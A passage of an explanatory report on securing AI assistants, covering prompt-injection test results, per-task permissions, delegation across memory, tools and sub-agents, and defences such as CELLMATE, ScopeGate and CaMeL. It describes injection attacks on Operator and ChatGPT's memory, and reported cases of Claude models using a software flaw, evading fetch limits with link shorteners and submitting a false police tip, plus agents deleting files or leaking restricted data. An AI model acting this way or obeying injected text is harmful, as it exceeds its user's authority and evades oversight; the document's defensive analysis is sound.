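These percentages do not estimate how often attackers succeed against products. For the Gemini models, Kurakin and colleagues turned off the safety classifiers and other defences that surround the model in Google's products. The attacking program could also retry an identical situation up to 320 times and learn from each response. Somebody who emails a stranger's assistant usually sees no response, although an attacker can practise on a private copy of the same assistant first.

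In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues kept the outside defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google sells it to developers. They used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, in which the attacker's goals are malicious. With an attacker based on GLM-5.3 and a limit of 25 queries, they succeeded in 6 scenarios, or 7.5%. In the main test, with the defences off, an attacker based on the same model succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 89% of scenarios. The defences may explain much of the difference, but the smaller test also used different scenarios, malicious goals and a sixth of the queries, so we can't tell how much.

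Critics could also object that harmless calls are a poor guide to harmful ones, since a model that records somebody's heart rate on a stranger's instructions might still refuse to empty a bank account. Kurakin and colleagues answer that an attack can consist of steps that look harmless one at a time. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are routine jobs for an administrator, but together they amount to ransomware. That is a good reason to care about the result, although their test stopped after one call and did not measure whether an attacker could get through a whole sequence. The difference between harmless and harmful calls matters less for a confused deputy because many damaging actions look ordinary, as when Meta's assistant did damage by sending password-reset links as part of its job.

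Kurakin and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic or OpenAI, so "most robust" means most robust of the seven.

### Figures from the developers' own tests

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, show how much the results depend on whether one counts single queries or repeated attempts. OpenAI attacked the model with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and counted individual queries. The failure rate on indirect prompt injection fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 100 of them would have a 98% chance of at least one success at the old rate and a 19% chance at the new one. With 1,000 attempts, the chance at the new rate would still be 88%.

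OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra to resist attacks. A high score against GPT-Red is therefore less informative than the same score against an attacker that wasn't used in training, for the reasons Nasr and colleagues gave.

OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra with its safeguards on, using 1,810 selected attacks from competitions earlier in 2026. The attacks aimed to steal or destroy data and make unauthorised payments, among other harms, and covered coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This 8.5% and the 0.21% from the other test can both be correct, because the tests used different attacks, goals and safeguards, and the 0.21% is a rate per query while the 8.5% is the chance that any of 15 attempts works.

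Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 raise the same question about units. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's guide to the model's June system card, reports that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded at a rate of 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, all 200 attempts failed in almost every scenario. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. Fable 5's 0.41% and Astra's 0.21% measure different quantities, so a buyer can't compare the models by picking the smaller number.

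Anthropic reported at the same time that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling the newer Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". That autumn, Edelman and colleagues' role spoofing attacks worked on Opus 5 too. Opus 5 may well have been harder to inject than earlier Claude models, as Cherny said, but its good record against other attacks had not ruled out this weakness.

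Comparing models is still the most dependable use of these figures. When OpenAI runs the same attacks on two of its models and one fails a third as often, a developer has a sound reason to prefer that one. But a developer who wants to let an assistant pay suppliers unattended needs an upper limit on how often any attacker could redirect a payment, and none of these tests provides one. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on hardening the model alone. Both companies released newer models in November 2026, and each release needs to be tested again, because a result for one set of weights is not evidence of the same result for the next.

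## Why is it hard to give an assistant only the permissions its task needs?

Testing can't put an upper limit on how often a model will be misled, but a developer can limit what the model can do when it happens. The obvious rule is least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs. Applying it requires someone who knows what those permissions are and a place where software can refuse everything else. Tymshare had both, because its compiler had a fixed purpose, so the owners could list the files it needed to open, and it could open them only through the operating system.

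### A phone app and a typed sentence

Phone apps still work much like the compiler. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of Android, whose developers define a set of possible permissions. An app's developer picks the ones the app needs, and the user sees them when installing it. The developer can choose once because the app does a fixed set of things. Anyone who doubts the choice can analyse the app's code to find, for example, where it uses the camera, and judge whether the app's stated function requires that.

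The developer of an assistant's runtime doesn't know what the user will ask. The user types the task just before the assistant starts, and the model works out the steps as it goes, so there is no program to analyse beforehand. If the developer has to choose permissions in advance, they have to cover every request a user might plausibly make. Most of those permissions will be unnecessary for the task at hand, even though each is necessary for some task.

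The alternative is to choose again for each task, once the user has typed it.

### Commenting on issue 745

Christodorescu and colleagues work through an example on GitLab, a website where programmers store code and track problems, called issues. A user tells a browser assistant to comment "we're done" on issue 745. The assistant needs to open issue 745 and write in its comment box. It should have no access to anything else in GitLab, or to any other site where the user is logged in.

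This policy is narrow enough that a hostile comment on the page could not get the assistant to delete the project or read the user's mail. But the policy depends on the issue number, so nobody could have written it before that number was known.

The user then asks for a summary of issue 745. The assistant still needs to read the page but no longer needs to write there, so the right policy is now narrower. If the system only adds permissions and never removes them, a user who asks for twenty different things in an afternoon will end up with an assistant that holds the permissions for all twenty.

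To change the policy, some part of the system has to interpret the new request, but the context window now contains the text of issue 745, which strangers may have written. If a model reads the whole context to decide what the assistant may do next, a stranger can influence the decision. Christodorescu and colleagues consider one safe option, erasing the context and working out the permissions again from the new request. This removes any hostile text, along with everything else the assistant had learned.

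In that example, the loss is small because the second request names the issue and the assistant can read the page again. If the user had typed "now tell Priya what changed", the assistant would have needed to remember what "changed" referred to.

A less drastic option is to keep the context but choose the new permissions from the user's messages alone. The stranger's text then can't influence which permissions the assistant gets, but it stays in the context while the assistant uses them. For example, a hostile passage might be harmless while the assistant can only write in one comment box. If the user then asks for an email, the assistant gets permission to send one, and the passage could influence how it uses that permission, which erasing the context would prevent.

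Christodorescu and colleagues leave the problem open, but they suggest writing policies in a formal language so that software can calculate how each new rule changes what the assistant can do overall. Such a calculation could show that a new rule gives access to the whole mailbox, but not whether the user meant to allow that. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also acknowledges that a system can perfectly enforce a policy the user did not intend.

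### Can a model choose the permissions?

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models choose permissions for a task. The researchers wrote lists of permissions for shopping, travel and code-hosting websites, and a model had to pick the smallest set that would let an assistant finish each task. Out of 209 tasks, GPT-5.1 chose correctly on 201, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 204 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 207. Some tasks also needed a value, such as a maximum price, and the models got both the permissions and the values right on 26 to 31 of the 32 shopping tasks that did.

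These are good results for models that are now a year old, but the test setup was favourable. Meng and colleagues had rewritten the tasks to include realistic conditions and to name the website clearly. The models also chose from a finished list, which is easier than writing rules from scratch. If a user asks for a coffee maker without naming a shop, the researchers' design grants no permissions. That is safe, but people often make requests without naming a shop.

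Models sometimes left out permissions that a task needed and sometimes chose extra ones. For the task of creating a wishlist and adding a sofa costing less than $300, one model left out the permission to add items to a list. It chose the permission to put items in the shopping cart up to a price limit, apparently because the limit matched. Users find out about a missing permission because the task stops, but an extra one causes no trouble until something misuses it.

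CELLMATE shows the user the chosen permissions and asks for confirmation. Users are unlikely to catch many of the unnecessary permissions this way, given how readily people approved Claude Code's prompts.

### Clicks, requests and intentions

Even a perfect list of permissions has no effect until software enforces it. Each request from Hardy's compiler named a file, so the operating system could check whether to allow access to that file. If an assistant has a send_email tool, software can check each call in a similar way, because the call contains the recipient and the text.

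A browser assistant has more basic tools, such as clicking, typing and scrolling. A click may open an email or delete it, depending on what is at that point on the screen. Meng and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows clicks only at position (246, 1023). The runtime could easily enforce this rule, but the allowed click would have different effects on different pages, and on the same page in a larger window.

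Blocking particular actions doesn't work well either. Meng and colleagues discuss a real attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser assistant, in which text in a public issue on GitHub, a code-hosting site, made the assistant fetch the user's private email address from another site, Hacker News, and pass it to the attacker. When the researchers tried the obvious precaution of stopping an assistant called browser-use from opening Hacker News directly, the assistant searched for the site and clicked on the result.

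At the other extreme, a rule could forbid anything the user didn't intend. This is the rule people want, but to enforce it, software would have to compare the user's request with the meaning of each action. Software can observe the clicks, but the rule depends on what they mean, a mismatch computer scientists call the semantic gap. The obvious candidate for making the comparison is another language model, which could also be misled.

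CELLMATE puts the check between these levels, on the requests a browser sends to a website. For example, the browser has to send a particular request to add an SSH key to a GitLab account, whichever buttons the assistant clicks. Such a key can give its holder access to the user's code. A browser extension examines each request and blocks those the policy doesn't allow. To interpret the requests, the extension needs a list from the website's developers that matches each one to a named action. Meng and colleagues wrote a 51-entry list for GitLab by hand.

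They then simulated an attacker with complete control of the assistant, so the test didn't depend on fooling a model. They wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted an attacker's goals, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token. The user's task was to comment on an issue, and the extension blocked all 12 scripts. This is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate, because rewording an attack can't change which requests the policy forbids.

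But this is evidence only about forbidden actions. Meng and colleagues chose goals that the policy ruled out, and they point out that the extension doesn't check what a permitted comment contains. An attacker who could get the assistant to write a secret into a comment would need no other permission. The permissions were also broader than in the issue 745 example, because they let the assistant read and write issues without limiting it to the one the user had named.

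Some of the information needed to enforce a permission is also missing from the requests. Suppose the user lets the assistant spend up to $50 on Amazon. The request that places the order doesn't contain the total, which appears only on the checkout page, so the extension has to read it there and remember it. If the assistant has just changed a quantity, the total on the page may be out of date, so the extension has to wait for it to update. And an assistant that may place any order below $50 can place two orders of $49 each, so the extension also has to count orders. Hardy's rule for opening a file similarly grew one reasonable condition at a time.

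Christodorescu and colleagues describe CELLMATE as one of two early attempts to find the right level for enforcement. Earlence Fernandes worked on both their paper and CELLMATE. The extension slowed page loading by 7% to 15% in tests, which hardly matters when the model takes longer to respond. The larger problem is that every website has to write its list and keep it current. If a list leaves out an action, the user has no more protection there than before. The extension also doesn't interpret WebSockets, connections that many sites use for live updates.

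An assistant therefore still uses its authority at identifiable points, but a check at those points works only if the software there can determine what the action means. For a browser assistant, someone has to supply that information for each site.

### Instructions the assistant should follow

Assistants often have to follow instructions they find while doing a task. A tool's documentation describes how to call the tool, and it is useful only if it changes what the model does. Add-ons such as Anthropic's Skills consist largely of instructions for the assistant to follow. A simpler policy, in which only the user gives instructions and the assistant treats everything else as information, would therefore be hard to apply across the board, although Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow roughly this policy with web pages.

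Content can also change a task without containing any command. In another version of the GitLab example, the user asks for a summary of an issue, and the assistant finds that the issue depends on a second one. A good assistant summarises both. Christodorescu and colleagues say this differs from a prompt injection in where the new direction came from and how far it changes the task.

Of these two tests, only the size of the change helps much here. The link to the second issue and a hostile request to publish the project's passwords could appear on the same page, in comments by people the user has never met, so their source doesn't distinguish them. But following the link means reading another page on the same site, while obeying the request means giving away secrets.

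*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a rule that relies on this difference. A user, administrator or developer sets the permissions, and outside content can't expand them on its own. The assistant can follow what it reads, but only within those limits. This deals with the passwords but creates a problem for the helpful summary. If the policy allows the assistant to open only issue 745, the user has to approve opening the second issue. Otherwise, the system has to allow all issues from the start, which is more than the task was known to need.

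Browsers face a similar problem, because most web pages load code written by other companies. Christodorescu and colleagues list four protections that make this reasonably safe:

- Content Security Policy lets a website specify which sources may supply code for its pages.
- The same-origin policy restricts which page data code from another source can read.
- Sandboxed frames keep outside content in a separate part of the page with fewer powers.
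- Subresource Integrity checks that a piece of code has not changed since the website's developer approved it.

All four protections depend on the browser being able to identify where each piece of code came from, which it usually can because each piece has its own web address. An assistant's runtime can identify the page it fetched, but a page can contain text by many people, and once the model has read it, the runtime can't identify which sentence led to an action. An equivalent of the first two protections would therefore have nothing reliable to act on.

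Assistants also lack a dependable equivalent of the browser's sandboxed frame. A browser can run an advertisement's code in a frame that has no access to the rest of the page, but a model reads a stranger's sentence together with everything else in its context window. The instruction hierarchy makes the model less likely to act on that sentence but doesn't prevent it.

Subresource Integrity is the easiest to imitate, at least in part. A runtime could compare a tool's description with a copy that somebody had approved, without understanding the text. But this works only for text that exists in advance, which rules out emails that haven't been written yet.

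A website's owner decides which outside code to include, but an assistant's user gives it a vague task and expects it to find the missing instructions itself. Android discourages apps from loading new code after installation, and a developer could similarly restrict an assistant to the user's own instructions, but users would then have to spell out every step.

### Exceeding a task with no attacker

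An assistant may also exceed its task without being misled by somebody else's text. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude models went beyond their tasks on real websites and servers, apparently without an attacker. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judges that the real-world effects were minimal.

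Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs that had them. The cases therefore show that assistants sometimes exceed their tasks, but not how often.

In the best-documented case, described by Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled in the site's form, saying it might have information about one of the murders.

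On that description, the task had hardly any limits. Filling in a form on the page was an obvious thing to try, and the model needed no special permission because the form was open to the public. A person doing the same exercise would have known that detectives read the answers. Anderson reports a separate case in which the limit was clearer. Claude should have stopped before submitting forms on a government website, but it submitted them.

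The Philadelphia model was not a confused deputy, because it was not acting for an outside party. Nobody had asked for the false tip or gained from it. The formal condition of Siu and colleagues doesn't hold either, because the person who set the task could also have submitted the form. The software flaw differs in another way, because Claude used access nobody had given it, while a confused deputy misuses access it properly holds.

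A misled assistant also usually drops the user's task, at least for a moment, and does what a stranger wants. In September, Anthropic wrote about more serious incidents in its cybersecurity tests, in which the models kept trying to solve the exercise but ignored the limits on how to solve it and attacked real systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. That rate can't be applied to office assistants, because the institute had told the model to break into the simulated network. The Philadelphia case is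 closer to ordinary use.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, treat this as a separate security goal, which they call agency control. A model should not exceed the user's intent, the privileges of its tools or the organisation's policy. An action can stay within one of these limits and still exceed another. The false tip, for example, was within the browser tool's privileges but was not something Anthropic's staff wanted.

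The difference matters when choosing a defence. Neither a detector for injected text nor a probe that checks whether the model has mistaken one speaker for another would have found anything in Philadelphia. A check on the action itself can work whether an attacker or the model's own error caused it, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims to block prohibited actions in both cases. But someone has to decide in advance which actions to prohibit, which is difficult when the assistant's task is to come up with something to do.

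The link-shortening cases add another difficulty, because a shortened link gives a page a second address that a rule comparing addresses can fail to match. A model trying to finish its task may find a gap in such a rule without an attacker pointing it out, as browser-use did when it searched for Hacker News.

Anthropic's new monitoring tools blocked every case in the October report, but the company already knew about those cases. According to Rijo, it has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tools reliably catch such behaviour. That restriction is easy to define and enforce, but it also rules out tests in which Claude needs the live web to do its task.

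## What happens when authority passes through memory, tools and other agents?

A permission fitted to a task limits an assistant only while it stays attached to that task. Hardy's compiler had two sources of authority, the customer and Tymshare's licence, and it opened the file itself. An assistant may use the permissions of a user, a company and several online services at once, and it often hands part of the work to another agent. Tymshare's hat-switching call, which let a program choose which authority to use, was already awkward when programs needed more than two. An assistant's runtime could need a separate authority for every user, task and helper agent.

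### Five layers of principals

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* sorts the principals into five layers:

- The human user starts the task. Every later action should stay within what this person delegated.
- The operator is the organisation that sets up the agent, supplies its credentials and decides its policies.
- The orchestrator is the main agent, which interprets the request, divides up the work and chooses tools.
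- Sub-agents do parts of the work, sometimes with credentials and memory of their own.
- Tool endpoints, such as a mailbox or a payment service, carry out the actions.

A user may ask for something the operator forbids, or an operator may connect a tool that a particular user has no right to use. A valid credential is therefore weak evidence that an action is authorized until someone establishes whose authority the agent is using and for which task.

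The review also separates records of who passed authority to whom from records of where each piece of text came from. A mailbox belongs in both, as a target of authority and a source of text. To judge a payment, software has to check whether anyone authorized the agent to pay and whose text led it to try.

### A summary that becomes a payment

The review traces a hypothetical request to summarise invoices through six steps. The table adds the check that an ordinary runtime or service would make at each step.

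| Step | Check that passes | Fact lost |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. | The user may read the inbox. | The task only requires reading, but no software records that limit. |
| The orchestrator reads a message containing a stranger's text. | The orchestrator may read the inbox. | Nothing in the context window reliably ties the text to its author. |
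| The text asks for a payment. | None applies, because no tool has acted yet. | It is no longer clear that the stranger, and not the user, wants the payment. |
| The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent. | The orchestrator may give the sub-agent work. | The sub-agent doesn't learn that the task was read-only. |
| The sub-agent calls the payment tool. | The credential is valid and covers payments. | The credential doesn't show which task it is serving. |
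| The payment service makes the payment. | The service recognises the caller. | The service can't trace the payment to the stranger's message. |

The hostile message and the lost limit are separate faults. If the orchestrator had passed on a read-only permission, the payment tool would have refused the call, even though the message had fooled the orchestrator. Without the message, the sub-agent would still have received more authority than the task needed, but probably nobody would have noticed.

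Tymshare's operating system could at least find both permissions when the compiler opened a file. The payment service receives only the finance credential, so it can't use the user's narrower permission instead. This is Tyler Close's objection to access lists. The review calls the general problem authority drift, in which the permission at the end of a task is broader, harder to trace or longer-lasting than the one the user gave.

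### Memory as a delayed channel

In the invoice example, the hostile text and the payment belong to the same task. An assistant with memory saves notes from one conversation and uses them in later ones, so hostile text can cause harm long after the assistant reads it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let text in an untrusted document or website add instructions to Memories, a feature that stores the user's preferences. The app then kept sending the user's later conversations to an attacker's server through requests for an invisible image.

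If outside content couldn't write to Memories, the instruction would not outlast the conversation. If the app could contact only approved servers, the instruction might stay in memory, but the conversations would not reach the attacker. Restricting the servers is the quicker repair, but it leaves the attacker's text in memory, which the assistant trusts, and the text might cause some other harm there.

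The delay makes the attack harder to catch because the hostile page is no longer in the conversation when the assistant sends the data out. A filter that examines the current conversation finds an ordinary request from the user and a note from the assistant's own memory. Erasing the context between tasks, the safe option that Christodorescu and colleagues considered, doesn't help because the assistant loads the note again. The runtime has to record where the text came from when it saves the note, because it may not be able to find out in the next conversation.

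*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) treats saving a note as an action that needs permission, like sending an email. Data also keeps its label in memory, so a confidential contract clause is still marked confidential when another agent reads it. This depends on the labels surviving when a model summarises or rewrites the data, which the prototype assumes.

### One identity for many clients

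The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* applies the term "confused deputy" to a fault that can occur without a model misreading anything. The deputy is a proxy server that connects many client programs to an outside service. The proxy uses the same fixed identity with the service, whichever client is making the request. When a user first agrees to the connection, the service may record that consent in a cookie in the user's browser.

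When a user agrees to let a proxy act for one client, the service's cookie records only the proxy. An attacker can exploit this if the proxy lets unknown clients register and doesn't ask the user to approve each one. The attacker's client requests access, the user follows a link, and the service finds the cookie and skips its consent page. The attacker's client then gets the user's access.

The guidance requires the proxy to keep its own list of the clients each user has approved. Before sending the user to the outside service, the proxy must also show a consent page that names the client and the permissions it requests. In July 2026 the protocol deprecated the feature that lets clients register themselves, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

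This is closer to cross-site request forgery than to prompt injection. The attacker has to trick the user into following a link but doesn't have to deceive a model, so the flaw would exist even if every model could perfectly identify the source of its instructions. It also has a conventional fix, because the proxy can check an exact client identity against a list. A consent page for each client wouldn't stop prompt injection, because the attacker works through an assistant the user has already approved.

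The same guidance forbids servers from accepting access tokens issued for other services. If a server forwards such a token, the next service may treat it as already checked, and its logs may show the wrong caller. Many servers fall well short of these rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote servers, in which over 40% offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that use OAuth, the protocol's standard for access tokens, and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

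### Limits that disappear at the first handoff

Agents can also lose track of a user's limits without an attacker. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 600 office tasks in which the user asked for some preparation and reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter while having a tool that could fax it. The same tasks went to single agents, groups of equal agents, and hierarchies in which supervisors divided the work among agents that held the tools.

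Averaged over five models, single agents carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, groups of equals in 0.7%, and hierarchies in 11.7%. Hierarchies also completed 97.1% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the other arrangements, so a developer who looks only at completed tasks would choose the arrangement in which agents most often exceed their authority.

In a hierarchy, a supervisor restates the request before it reaches an agent with tools. More than 70% of lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, whether the hierarchy had one level or three. Deeper hierarchies still did more harm. Agents took reserved actions in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. Xu and colleagues conclude that the extra levels mostly gave agents more opportunities to act after a limit had already been lost. They can't isolate the effect of depth, because deeper hierarchies also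 had more handoffs and more tool calls.

The choice of models for each role made a large difference. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role in a hierarchy, it often dropped the user's limit from its instructions but took a reserved action in only 1.0% of tasks, because its workers refrained even without the limit. When Sol supervised workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%. When Nano supervised Nano workers in the same hierarchies, the rate averaged about 9.4%, so the mixed team did worse than a team of either model alone. Companies have a financial reason to build such mixed teams, and testing Sol by itself would not have revealed the problem.

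The count of reserved actions is more reliable than the count of lost limits, because fixed rules identified the actions, while a language model judged whether a limit had survived. When checked against human judgments, the model found 83% of the losses. The tasks were synthetic and excluded programming, but Xu and colleagues cite a real programming case from July 2026. A user asked an agent in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI attributed the deletion to an agent that had full access to the computer's files, which the request had not authorised.

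These agents were not confused deputies, because no outsider directed them. But the benchmark measures the same kind of loss as the fourth step of the invoice example, so that loss can happen without an attacker. Xu and colleagues reduced unauthorised actions in every set of models by comparing each call with the user's original request, which was stored outside the hierarchy. This interfered with the work far less than having agents pass along permissions that narrowed at each handoff.

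### Why agents trust other agents

A limit can also fail because the receiving agent doesn't check whom a request is for. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated an employee who asks an assistant a legitimate planning question. The assistant can't open the relevant record, so it asks a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist can read the whole record, but the employee is allowed to see only the public parts.

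Restricted data reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. Each of the ten models tested leaked it in between one and nine of its nine runs. These leaks meet the formal condition of Siu and colleagues, because the employee lacked a permission that the specialist had. The employee hadn't asked for anything private, and no text in the system was hostile.

Specialists could send the assistant a question, and the system would have replied with the employee's identity and permissions, but none of them asked what the employee was allowed to see. The tool was described only as a way to send a question to the agent that had delegated the task, so a model had little reason to think it could be used to check permissions. The assistant provided almost no second check, passing on 70 of the 73 leaks it received.

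A model's sense of what is private is a poor substitute for knowing who is asking. In the human-resources runs, salaries never reached the employee, but performance ratings did in 21 of 30 runs. The models may have recognised salaries as private whoever was asking, or they may have found them less relevant to the question.

The experiment doesn't establish why the specialists trusted the assistant. In all 90 runs, Ma and colleagues presented the request as coming from a trusted peer, encouraged complete answers and left out the employee's permissions. They didn't vary trust on its own. Trust is reasonable in this arrangement, because the assistant is a real colleague with a real question and the specialist's job is to answer it. To refuse, the specialist would have to suspect that the assistant was asking for someone with fewer rights.

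An experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that a sender's position also affects how carefully an agent checks. A reporter blamed an outside company for an outage, although the logs showed an internal cause. Reviewing agents repeated the false claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern. When it came from a vice-president with power over them, they repeated it in 20.0% of runs and opened fewer records. In a follow-up of 48 runs, the title alone didn't increase errors. Power over the reviewer appeared to increase them, though chance could explain that result.

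Sending the employee's permissions along with the request stopped the leaks in all 20 runs. Ma and colleagues tested this repair with only one model. They also counted the task as done if the answer contained a relevant keyword, so the result is better evidence that the repair stops leaks than that the answers are useful.

### Authority that no single agent had

Several agents can together give away more than any of them could alone. In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, each customer-service agent could pay a customer up to $20 without approval, but the company capped payments at $40 per customer per quarter. The customer asked several agents for compensation and hid the earlier payments. In 47 of 60 runs, the total exceeded $40 even though every payment was within the $20 limit.

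Ignorance doesn't fully explain the overspending. In one run, three payments of $15, $20 and $5 had already reached the $40 cap. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10. The next agent read the new total and paid $15, bringing it to $65. The cap appeared in an employee handbook, but no software enforced it. A check that only compared each payment with the $20 per-call limit would have approved all five.

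Agents can also record an approval that nobody gave. In a third simulation, a finance manager tentatively supported an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had never considered it. In 38 of 150 runs, after the information had passed through several agents, the final email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. The error most often began in the customer database, where none of the status field's four options could record one manager's tentative support. An authorization check that used that field would then have relied on a false approval.

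### When the task is over

Authority can also last too long. A credential may still be valid after its task has ended, and a call that was reasonable as the first step may not be as the fiftieth. Sub-agents make this harder to control because one that is queued when the user cancels the task may still start work afterwards.

Tran-Truong and colleagues cancelled the main task in five office workflows and then had a worker agent try to send its result. A fixed list of approved destinations allowed all five attempts because the destinations were still on it. Their prototype blocked all five because it checked whether every grant of authority between the user and the worker was still active. The attempts were scripted and the prototype followed a rule written for this case, so the test confirms that the rule works but doesn't show how often cancelled agents keep going in practice.

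Dantuluri and Sundi propose eight requirements for delegation, which include tracing authority to a person, narrowing it at each handoff, revoking it promptly and keeping a complete record. By their reading, the three agent frameworks they examined meet none of the eight by default. The Model Context Protocol fully meets the requirement for short-lived credentials and partly meets five others, including revocation, but has no rule for narrowing authority between agents.

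In a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent could take all of them with one shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with permissions limited to its task. Both numbers follow from the simulation's setup, so they don't estimate the risk in any real company. They do show how the danger grows, since every new tool adds to what a sub-agent with the shared credential can do, even if its task stays the same.

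Revocation is even harder when agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can cancel a task throughout its own system, but if one of its agents has passed the work to a supplier's agent, the company needs the supplier's cooperation to stop it. In an open environment, the company may not know whom to ask.

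## Can the classic remedies be applied to assistants?

Hardy's remedies determined, before a program acted, whose authority it was using. The closest equivalent for a language model is a rule that its privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. David C quotes this rule in the NCSC guidance, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model that has read a supplier's email can't make payments from the customer's bank account, because the supplier can't.

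### Dropping to the sender's privileges

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise today's messages and send the summary to her manager. While the assistant has read only her request, it has all her permissions. It then opens a message from a stranger. Strangers aren't allowed to search her inbox, delete her messages or send mail from her address, so the runtime now refuses those calls. If the message contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, the instruction fails even if the model tries to follow it.

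The rule also covers users who ask for something they have no right to. Meta's account-recovery assistant was processing requests from people who had not proved who they were. If it had been limited to an anonymous visitor's privileges, it could not have sent a reset link to an address the visitor chose. The rule therefore works for both the narrow and the broad meaning of "confused deputy".

But the rule also blocks the second half of the user's request. The assistant can't email the manager, because the stranger couldn't have done so from the user's account. Taken literally, the rule even interferes with the summary, because the day's second message comes from somebody else and the first sender had no right to read it. A developer can avoid this by summarising each message in a separate context and having ordinary software display the summaries. The ability to send email is harder to restore,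 because the user wants the assistant to use her authority on text that strangers wrote.

David C calls the rule "attractively simple", and it may be enough for an assistant that only reads and reports. But assistants that also act need a way to keep some privileges after reading a stranger's text.

### Checking every call

One option is to leave the permission in place and check each use of it. Mellafe Zuvic proposed ScopeGate for this purpose after finding that common frameworks lack per-call authorization. ScopeGate is ordinary software between the model and the tools, and it puts each proposed call through five stages:

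1. Scope: the tool must appear in the operator's policy.
2. Authorization: each restricted argument must have a value from a list the operator has approved, such as a merchant's verified payout accounts.
3. Money ceiling: a payment must be a finite number between zero and the tool's limit.
4. Idempotency: an action that must not happen twice needs a key from trusted software that identifies the request, which limits repeats.
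5. Default deny: ScopeGate refuses any call that has not passed every stage, including calls that cause an error.

The policy has to come from outside the model. Hostile text can make the model propose an attacker's account in place of the merchant's, but it can't add that account to the approved list unless the model can write or extend the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore allows no model to draft the policy in advance or update it during a conversation. This rule is stricter than CELLMATE's, which let a model choose permissions from the user's request. It suits a payment assistant with a few known accounts better than an office assistant whose next task nobody can predict.

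ScopeGate blocked all 48 attempts to get past its checks in a fixed test set, which included misspelled tool names, altered account numbers and odd amounts. These tests had exposed a fault in an earlier version, which refused amounts above the ceiling but accepted the special value "not a number" because it does not count as greater than any number. In a second test, a language model saw the reasons for each refusal and revised its attempts over 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls the model produced.

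These tests are small, and Mellafe Zuvic designed the control, chose the attacks and ran the evaluation. If the 29 calls were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. But for a program like this, the code is better evidence than the sample, because the published decision procedure is about twenty lines long and a reviewer can work out what it does with any call, which nobody can do for a model. The tests provide less evidence about how often the control would block legitimate calls, since they included only ten from the payment models, all of which went through.

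ScopeGate's procedure checks each argument against its own list, so it would allow a refund below the ceiling to a real customer who was not owed one. It can show that a value is acceptable but has no record of who chose it.

### A plan that strangers can't change

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, keeps that record. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

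1. A planning model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder. The program already contains the reminder's subject and text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. It labels the email with its source and with the people who may read it. The planning model never sees the email.
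3. The program passes the email to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address. The address inherits the email's labels.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If it is unknown, the system can ask the user.

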